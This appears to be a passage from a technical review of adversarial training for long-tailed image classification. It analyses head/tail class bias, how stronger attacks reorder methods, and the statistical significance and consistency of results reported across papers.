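The last term in the exponent is an offset that depends only on class sizes. For a picture of a truck, it adds 3.9 to the airplane logit. For a picture of an airplane, it subtracts 3.9 from the truck logit, so the loss assigns the two classes equal probability when the airplane logit is 3.9 below the truck logit.

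At test time, the corrected network predicts truck wherever a network that has learned the class frequencies exactly would predict airplane with a lead over truck of less than 3.9. The trucks among these images are now classified correctly, but the airplanes are misclassified.

Zhao and colleagues report that, under AutoAttack, BSL's accuracy is 7.11 points higher than PGD-AT's on tail classes and 24.74 points lower on head classes. Although the head-class drop is about 3.5 times the tail-class gain, BSL's all-class accuracy is still 0.74 points higher.

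Yue and colleagues explain that the negative handicap makes the network learn worse representations of the head classes. RoBal tries to compensate with an extra margin that grows with class size:

m_i = (τ_m / s) · log(n_i / n_min) + m_0

Here n_min is the size of the smallest class, s is the scale of the cosine classifier's logits, and τ_m and m_0 are settings. When Yue and colleagues added this margin to a version of RoBal that lacked it, all-class accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 28.64% to 29.54%.

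The formula also supports *TAET*'s point that a correction based on class size can miss weak classes. Cats have 1,357 training images and dogs have 568, so on a picture of a cat, the loss allows the cat logit to be lower than the dog logit by log(1,357/568), or about 0.9. Compared with ordinary training, this favours dogs over cats, even though cats are usually the weaker class. Both classes are in the tail under the 80% rule, so tail-class accuracy would show only the net result.

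### A two-class model of the exchange

Zhang and colleagues analyse a case simple enough to solve exactly, with a common "head" class and a rare "tail" class. Every feature of an image follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and its mean is positive for the head class and negative for the tail class. The mean has size μ₁ for "robust" features and a smaller size, μ₂, for "non-robust" ones. The attack can move each feature by ε, which is between μ₂ and μ₁.

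The classifier adds up the features with non-negative weights, adds a constant and predicts the head class if the result is positive. The best attack simply moves every feature by ε towards the wrong class. The error formulas of Zhang and colleagues then give these robust accuracies:

head = Φ(m + b)

tail = Φ(m − b)

m = [ (μ₁ − ε) · S₁ + (μ₂ − ε) · S₂ ] / σ

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. S₁ and S₂ are the total weights on the robust and non-robust features, with all the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The robust margin m is the average distance, in standard deviations, between an attacked image and an unbiased boundary, and it is negative if the average attacked image is on the wrong side. The bias b is the classifier's constant divided by σ, and a positive b favours the head class.

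Training sets the bias. If the head class has K times as many training images and both classes face the same attack, the classifier with the fewest training errors has

b = log K / (2m)

as long as m is positive. The bias grows with the imbalance, and it also grows as the attack shrinks m. Take K = 50. At m = 1.5, head-class accuracy is 99.7% and tail-class accuracy is 57.8%. At m = 1, head-class accuracy edges up to 99.8% and tail-class accuracy drops to 17.0%. Cho and colleagues derive the same dependence in their own two-class model.

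In this model, correcting for class size the way Balanced Softmax does amounts to setting K to 1, which makes b zero. RobustLT reaches zero by another route, because its harder training attack on the rare class pushes the boundary away from that class. If m_head and m_tail are the margins under the two training attacks, the bias vanishes when

m_head² − m_tail² = 2 log K

For K = 50 the right-hand side is 7.8, so a head-class margin of 3 would need a tail-class margin of about 1.1. CFA does the reverse on long-tailed data when it gives the more robust head classes the larger budget. This is consistent with the small drop in tail-class accuracy when CFA is combined with TRADES.

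A method can also overcorrect for class imbalance, leaving accuracy lower on head classes than on tail classes. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 5, Zhang and colleagues report that AT-BSL with RobustLT has 25.92% all-class and 26.07% tail-class accuracy under PGD, which implies a head-class accuracy of about 25.3%. Without RobustLT, head-class accuracy was about 27.2% and tail-class accuracy was 25.34%.

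### Why a stronger attack can favour a head-biased model

The same formulas show how an attack can change the ranking when we compare a classifier with no bias to one with b = 1 at several values of m. Accuracies are in percent, and h / t is the number of head-class points lost for each tail-class point gained when the bias is removed.

| m | No bias, either class | b = 1, head | b = 1, tail | b = 1, average | h / t |
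|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 69.1 | 93.3 | 30.9 | 62.1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 84.1 | 15.9 | 50.0 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 30.9 | 69.1 | 6.7 | 37.9 | 1.6 |
| −1.5 | 6.7 | 30.9 | 0.6 | 15.7 | 4.0 |

At m = +0.5, adding the bias lowers the average from 69.1% to 62.1%. At m = −0.5, it raises the average from 30.9% to 37.9%, while tail-class accuracy falls to 6.7%. The unbiased classifier has higher tail-class accuracy in every row, so only the ranking by average changes.

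This happens because of where most of the attacked images lie. When m is negative, the centre of each class has crossed the unbiased boundary. Shifting the boundary to favour the head class then corrects the dense middle of that class and misclassifies only the thinner part of the tail class that was still correct. When m is positive, the same shift moves the boundary into the dense part of the tail class.

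A larger perturbation budget lowers m directly. A better search has a similar effect, because an attack that fails to find the best perturbation works like one with a smaller budget. So replacing a weaker attack with a stronger one can reverse the ranking of two classifiers on all-class accuracy, with no change in the tail. This happened with BSL and TRADES on CIFAR-10-LT, although TRADES also differs from BSL in ways the model leaves out.

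The model makes a prediction that published figures can test. If an add-on mostly removes head bias, its h / t should be higher under AutoAttack than under Carlini-Wagner. These are the ratios for Zhao and colleagues' set-ups on CIFAR-10-LT, each compared with its base method:

| Base method | Adding DAFA, CW | Adding DAFA, AA | Adding RobustLT, CW | Adding RobustLT, AA | Adding CGRm, CW | Adding CGRm, AA |
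|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 4.1 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| TRADES | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| AWP | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The ratio rises in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is AWP + RobustLT, whose published figures look wrong. The pattern is weaker on CIFAR-100-LT and TinyImageNet-LT, which have less imbalance to correct. The ratio rises in 11 of 16 comparisons on those datasets, excluding the suspect AWP + DAFA result and one case with no tail gain under Carlini-Wagner.

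This illustration uses a two-class model, and its numbers shouldn't be applied to the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues say that the linear classifier and normal distributions are simplifications meant to give qualitative insight. The comparison above also keeps m the same for both classifiers, whereas real methods change the margin and the bias together.

The size of the tail also matters. With two equally weighted classes, a head-biased model gains on average once h / t exceeds 1. If the tail had 80% of the weight, h / t would have to exceed 4, which in the table happens only at about m = −1.5. At m = −0.5, the biased classifier's weighted average would be 19.2%, compared with 30.9% for the unbiased one.

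The extreme case is a classifier that predicts the same class for every image. If m is negative throughout training, no finite bias minimises the training errors in the two-class model, and the best classifier always predicts the head class. On CIFAR-10-LT, a classifier that always predicted "airplane" would have 10% all-class accuracy, 50% head-class accuracy and 0% tail-class accuracy. No attack could lower any of these accuracies, because the prediction doesn't depend on the image.

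At a budget of 8/255, this classifier would rank below all 17 set-ups on CIFAR-10-LT, whose lowest all-class accuracy is 26.95% under AutoAttack. But as the budget grows, the accuracy of classifiers that use the image falls towards zero, while the constant classifier's accuracy stays at 10%. At a large enough budget, it would have the highest all-class accuracy even though its accuracy on trucks is always zero.

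## Whether the reversals exceed noise and differences in protocol

Most of the reversals in all-class accuracy involve gaps of about one percentage point or less. Gaps that small can come from the particular images in the test set, from chance in training, or from differences in how two groups ran their experiments.

### Sampling error from the test images

Suppose a classifier's robust accuracy is p over all the images it might meet, and we test it on n of them. The measured accuracy has a standard error of

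SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and falls within two standard errors of p about 95% of the time. At 30% accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000), or 0.46 points. At 20% accuracy on 1,000 images, the size of one CIFAR-10 class, it is 1.3 points.

Both accuracies in a comparison have such an error. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 0.65 points for two methods with accuracies near 30%. A gap then has to reach about 1.3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

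The table applies this to three of the reversals. The first two come from Zhao and colleagues, and the last from Zhang and colleagues, who used PGD. The test sets have 10,000 images, 8,000 of them from tail classes.

| Comparison | Attack and classes | Gap (points) | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL over TRADES, CIFAR-10-LT | CW, all | +0.81 | 0.66 | 1.2 |
| | AA, all | −1.14 | 0.65 | 1.8 |
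| | AA, tail | +5.30 | 0.63 | 8.4 |
| CGRm over RobustLT, both on TRADES, CIFAR-100-LT | CW, all | +0.15 | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| | AA, all | −0.27 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| | AA, tail | +0.40 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| The same pair, TinyImageNet-LT | CW, all | +0.09 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| | AA, all | −0.14 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| | AA, tail | +1.01 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| RoBal over TAET, CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 100 | PGD, all | +1.22 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
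| | PGD, tail | −1.83 | 0.62 | 2.9 |

None of the all-class gaps reaches two standard errors. Those between CGRm and RobustLT are 9 to 27 images out of 10,000, so there is no good evidence that either method leads under either attack. The tail-class gaps are less likely to be noise. BSL's lead over TRADES is far larger than chance would explain and TAET's lead over RoBal is fairly clear, but CGRm's lead over RobustLT is borderline on TinyImageNet-LT and could easily be chance on CIFAR-100-LT.

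The six add-ons that raised tail-class accuracy and lowered all-class accuracy under AutoAttack show a similar pattern. None of their all-class losses exceeds 1.3 standard errors, but two of their tail-class gains exceed 2 standard errors: DAFA's on CIFAR-10-LT (5.3) and CGRm's on CIFAR-100-LT (2.6). CGRm's margin term also gives a clear tail-class gain (3.5), with an all-class loss that may be due to chance (0.7).

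The formula slightly overstates the standard error of an all-class average because it treats the number of test images from each class as random, but that number is fixed in a balanced test set. Calculating the error separately for head and tail images lowers the standard error of TRADES's AutoAttack lead over BSL from 0.65 to 0.57 points, which makes the lead two standard errors.

### Pairing the results image by image

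Both methods also face the same test images. An image that is hard for one network is usually hard for another, so much of the luck in the choice of images cancels out. A paired test takes advantage of this by looking only at the images on which the two networks disagree. If only the first network gets b images right and only the second gets c right, then

gap = (b − c) / n

SE ≈ √(b + c) / n

and the gap is (b − c) / √(b + c) standard errors. This is McNemar's test. The fewer disagreements there are, the smaller the gap it can detect.

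Published accuracies give b − c but only set limits on b + c, the number of images that exactly one of the two networks gets right. Under AutoAttack, TRADES gets 538 more head-class images right than BSL and 424 fewer tail-class images, so b + c is at least 962. It is at most about 4,340, which puts TRADES's overall lead of 114 images between 1.7 and 3.7 standard errors. The lead would be 1.9 standard errors if the networks' successes were independent within the head and within the tail, and more if the networks tended to fail on the same images. Under Carlini-Wagner, BSL's lead of 81 images is between 1.2 and 2.4 standard errors.

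To run the test, we need a right-or-wrong result for each image from both networks, with the images in the same order. These results take up 1,250 bytes per network and attack, so authors could easily publish them.

We can be more confident that switching from Carlini-Wagner to AutoAttack lowers BSL's accuracy more than it lowers TRADES's. If AutoAttack succeeds on nearly every image where Carlini-Wagner does, it finds about 298 further errors for BSL and 103 for TRADES. The difference is 195 images, with a standard error of about √(298 + 103), or 20. The switch therefore almost certainly shifts the comparison between these two networks by about two points, even if we can't be sure which was ahead under Carlini-Wagner.

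### Variation between training runs

The errors so far apply to fixed weights. Retraining from a new random start or drawing different images for the long-tailed training set would change the weights. Zhang and colleagues generated each training set three times and reported the mean and standard deviation. For all-class accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-LT, their twelve standard deviations range from 0.15 to 0.86 points, with a root mean square of 0.38. The gap between single runs of two methods would therefore typically vary by about 0.5 points (0.38 × √2) through training alone.

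Zhao and colleagues do not report standard deviations for their Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack results. If their training runs vary by a similar amount, TRADES's AutoAttack lead over BSL has a standard error of about 0.8 points from training and sampling combined, so the lead is only about 1.5 standard errors. The TRADES network they tested may well be better on average than their BSL network, but it is less certain that TRADES would win again after retraining. Replication by another group is more convincing, and in Wu and colleagues' 2021 results AutoAttack also shifted a comparison towards TRADES by a similar amount.

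The gap between RoBal and TAET is averaged over three draws. The standard deviations for all-class accuracy are 0.56 and 0.45 points, so the standard error of the gap is √((0.56² + 0.45²) / 3), or 0.41 points. RoBal leads in all-class accuracy by 2.9 standard errors, and TAET leads in tail-class accuracy by 4.4. With so few draws, the 95% threshold is about 2.8 standard errors instead of the usual 2, and RoBal's lead barely exceeds it.

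Even that depends on how the authors calculated the deviations. Some software divides the sum of squared differences by the number of draws instead of by one less than that number. If theirs did this, the two leads fall to 2.4 and 3.6 standard errors, and only TAET's passes. The authors published their splits, so anyone could retrain both methods on the same three draws and compare them draw by draw.

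At a ratio of 10, AWP's all-class lead over REAT is less than one standard error by the same calculation, while REAT's tail-class lead is 5.5 standard errors. Cho and colleagues report no standard deviations, but an estimate from sampling error alone gives a similar result for RoBal and AT-BSL on CIFAR-10-LT. RoBal's 11.1-point lead on trucks is 5.6 standard errors, and AT-BSL's all-class lead is 0.8 standard errors. In most of these reversals, the tail-class gap exceeds noise but the all-class accuracies are nearly tied.

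The two parts of the method by Xian and colleagues are an exception. Pushing the weight vectors towards equal lengths and angles gave 2.40 points more balanced robustness than constraining the perturbations, a difference of 6.8 standard errors over three random seeds. Constraining the perturbations did 0.90 points better on tail classes, but that difference is only 2.2 standard errors, below the threshold for three runs.

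### Why figures don't carry over between papers

Differences between papers can be much larger than any of these errors. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-LT, Zhao and colleagues report 32.29% accuracy for RoBal, while Zhang and colleagues report 28.92% with the same type of WideResNet and the same imbalance ratio. RoBal leads Balanced Softmax by 2.65 points in Zhao's paper but trails it by 5.65 in Zhang's.

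Even when two papers use the same dataset name, they may be measuring different things:

| Paper | Tail, CIFAR-10-LT | Tail, CIFAR-100-LT | Tail, TinyImageNet-LT | Main imbalance ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Last 8 | Last 80 | 16 of 20 classes | 50, 10, 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Last 8 | Last 80 | 160 of 200 classes | 50, 10, 10 |
| Cho and colleagues | Last 1 | Last 10 | 20 of 200 classes | 50, 10, 10 |
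| *TAET* | Last 5 | No tail results | Not used | 10 |
| Xian and colleagues | No cut-off given | No cut-off given | No cut-off given | 100 |

Accuracy depends partly on the number of classes, since random guessing is right 5% of the time with 20 classes and 0.5% with 200. The smaller version of TinyImageNet-LT also has a much smaller test set. Zhang and colleagues report averages consistent with 50 test images per class, which would make 800 for the tail. At 20% accuracy, the standard error on 800 images is 1.4 points. Adding RobustLT to REAT raises tail-class accuracy under PGD from 19.33% to 20.54% here, a gain that could be due to chance.

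In tests by Cho and colleagues on CIFAR-100-LT, AT-BSL's accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 18.65% at an imbalance ratio of 5 to 10.91% at a ratio of 50. Its tail-class accuracy under PGD falls from 18.2% to 4.2%.

Data augmentation reversed the ranking of RoBal and AT-BSL when Cho and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 10. Without AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image alterations, RoBal's accuracy under AutoAttack was 16.78% and AT-BSL's was 15.73%. With it, AT-BSL reached 18.66% and RoBal 17.05%. Augmentation probably also explains part of AT-BSL's lead over RoBal in Zhang and colleagues' results.

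**Choice of weights.** Cho and colleagues give these AutoAttack results for CIFAR-10-LT:

| Method | Weights with the best PGD accuracy (%) | Final weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AT-BSL | 32.27 | 27.46 |
| AWP | 30.35 | 30.35 |

AT-BSL leads by 1.92 points at its peak and trails by 2.89 points at the end of training. Those gaps are 2.9 and 4.5 standard errors, so the reversal from choosing different weights is clearer relative to noise than the reversal between BSL and TRADES from switching attacks. *TAET* uses final weights for every method, while Zhao and colleagues give no rule for choosing weights.

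*TAET* reports that AT-BSL has 15.67% balanced robustness under a 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack and 25.26% under AutoAttack. These two figures probably measure different things, because the appendix gives the formula for the original L2 version of Carlini-Wagner. If both attacks had the same perturbation budget, the gap would mean that AutoAttack missed many errors that Carlini-Wagner found.

The correlation between the paper's Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack rankings of 11 methods is only 0.50. TRADES leads AT-BSL by 11.75 points under Carlini-Wagner but trails it by 5.63 under AutoAttack. Chance can't explain gaps that large, but a different version of the attack could. These gaps are therefore poor evidence of how the methods rank under the fixed-budget attack.

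### Checking AutoAttack against PGD

A reader can catch some problems by comparing tables within a paper. For the same weights, accuracy under AutoAttack should not be higher than under 20-step PGD, except perhaps by a few images.

The WideResNet results of Zhao and colleagues fail this check for plain PGD-AT on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | PGD, all classes (%) | AutoAttack, all classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
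| CIFAR-10-LT | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 17.22 | 17.42 |
| TinyImageNet-LT | 10.53 | 12.74 |

The other 16 set-ups pass on all three benchmarks for all-class accuracy. For tail-class accuracy, BSL also fails on CIFAR-10-LT, where it scores 19.09% under PGD and 22.59% under AutoAttack.

Testing different weights could make accuracy higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, even if both attacks worked properly. In the results of Cho and colleagues, PGD-AT's final weights have 26.98% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10-LT, while its peak weights have 27.57% under AutoAttack. The same happens on the other two benchmarks. But using final weights for one table and peak weights for the other would also put AT-BSL's AutoAttack accuracy above its PGD accuracy, by nearly three points, so if Zhao and colleagues had done this for every method, it would probably have affected more rows. They may have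 retrained PGD-AT for the second table, but they don't say so.

Whatever the cause, it weakens some of the reversals between all-class and tail-class accuracy. Four of the six add-on reversals under AutoAttack use these PGD-AT rows as their baseline. Under PGD, the add-ons raise all-class accuracy in all four cases:

| Benchmark | Added to PGD-AT | Change under PGD (points) | Change under AutoAttack (points) |
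|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | DAFA | +2.74 | −0.17 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | DAFA | +0.84 | −0.66 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | RobustLT | +1.33 | −0.51 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | CGRm | +2.32 | −0.17 |

The losses under AutoAttack may occur only because the second table has a better PGD-AT network. The two reversals with TRADES as the baseline don't have this problem. Adding DAFA to TRADES lowers all-class accuracy and raises tail-class accuracy under both attacks on CIFAR-100-LT and TinyImageNet-LT, although the all-class losses under PGD are only 0.12 and 0.16 points.

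Identical rows may also indicate a reporting error. On TinyImageNet-LT, the WideResNet results for BSL and for PGD-AT + RobustLT share the same four figures (41.65%, 36.90%, 14.71% and 12.17%). Two different networks are very unlikely to match on all four, so someone probably copied one row over the other. Their Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack results differ. Identical rows can also be harmless. The "Base AT" row in the ablation by Xian and colleagues repeats their TRADES results, presumably because TRADES was their base method.

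### Checking all-class accuracy against balanced robustness

On a balanced test set, all-class accuracy and balanced robustness are the same number. Xian and colleagues report different figures for CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, and their appendix gives a third set. These are the AutoAttack results for four methods, including their own, Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training (MCAT), and the method of Cho and colleagues, which they call Self-Distill:

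| Method | Overall, main table (%) | Balanced robustness (%) | Overall, appendix, ratio 100 (%) | Overall, appendix, ratio 20 (%) | Overall, appendix, ratio 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBal | 29.10 | 20.60 | 25.90 | 29.10 | 31.80 |
| Self-Distill | 31.50 | 23.10 | 28.10 | 31.20 | 33.40 |
| AT-BSL | 31.20 | 22.80 | 27.30 | 30.80 | 32.90 |
| MCAT | 34.60 | 27.40 | 31.50 | 33.10 | 34.60 |

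A wrong ratio in the main table's heading would not explain why its overall figures differ from the appendix's. RoBal's main figure matches the appendix at a ratio of 20, MCAT's matches at a ratio of 10, and the other two don't match at any ratio. The paper says it reports both the best and the final weights, but these tables give one figure per method and don't identify the weights used. The main and appendix figures could therefore differ because they come from different weights.

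An unbalanced test set would explain the gap between overall accuracy and balanced robustness even if both describe the same network, and the CIFAR-10-LT results give some support for this. At an imbalance ratio of 100, plain adversarial training has 45.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly higher than the 44.04% that Croce and Hein measured for Madry and colleagues' classifier, which was trained on the full balanced dataset. A test set made up mostly of easy head-class images could produce such a high figure.

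Other results fit this explanation less well. An unbalanced test set should widen the gap most for methods that favour head classes. In *TAET*, which almost certainly used such a test set, the gap under AutoAttack ranges from 8.7 to 13.0 points. In the CIFAR-100-LT results of Xian and colleagues, the gap is between 8.4 and 9.0 points for all nine baselines, from plain adversarial training to AT-BSL.

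The balanced scores are also high. Xian and colleagues report 22.80% balanced robustness for AT-BSL at a ratio of 100, about twice the 10.91% that Cho and colleagues found at the milder ratio of 50. Both papers use a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100-LT by default. Balanced robustness gives every class the same weight, so an unbalanced test set can't explain the difference, and there is no explanation in the appendix.

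MCAT's lead within the paper is much larger than the variation between seeds. It beats the runner-up, Self-Distill, by 4.30 points in balanced robustness and 3.90 in tail-class accuracy, both more than ten standard errors. If every method was evaluated the same way, the ranking could be right even though the figures can't be compared with those in other papers. The test set's class sizes and the accuracy for each class would show whether the overall and balanced figures come from the same network.
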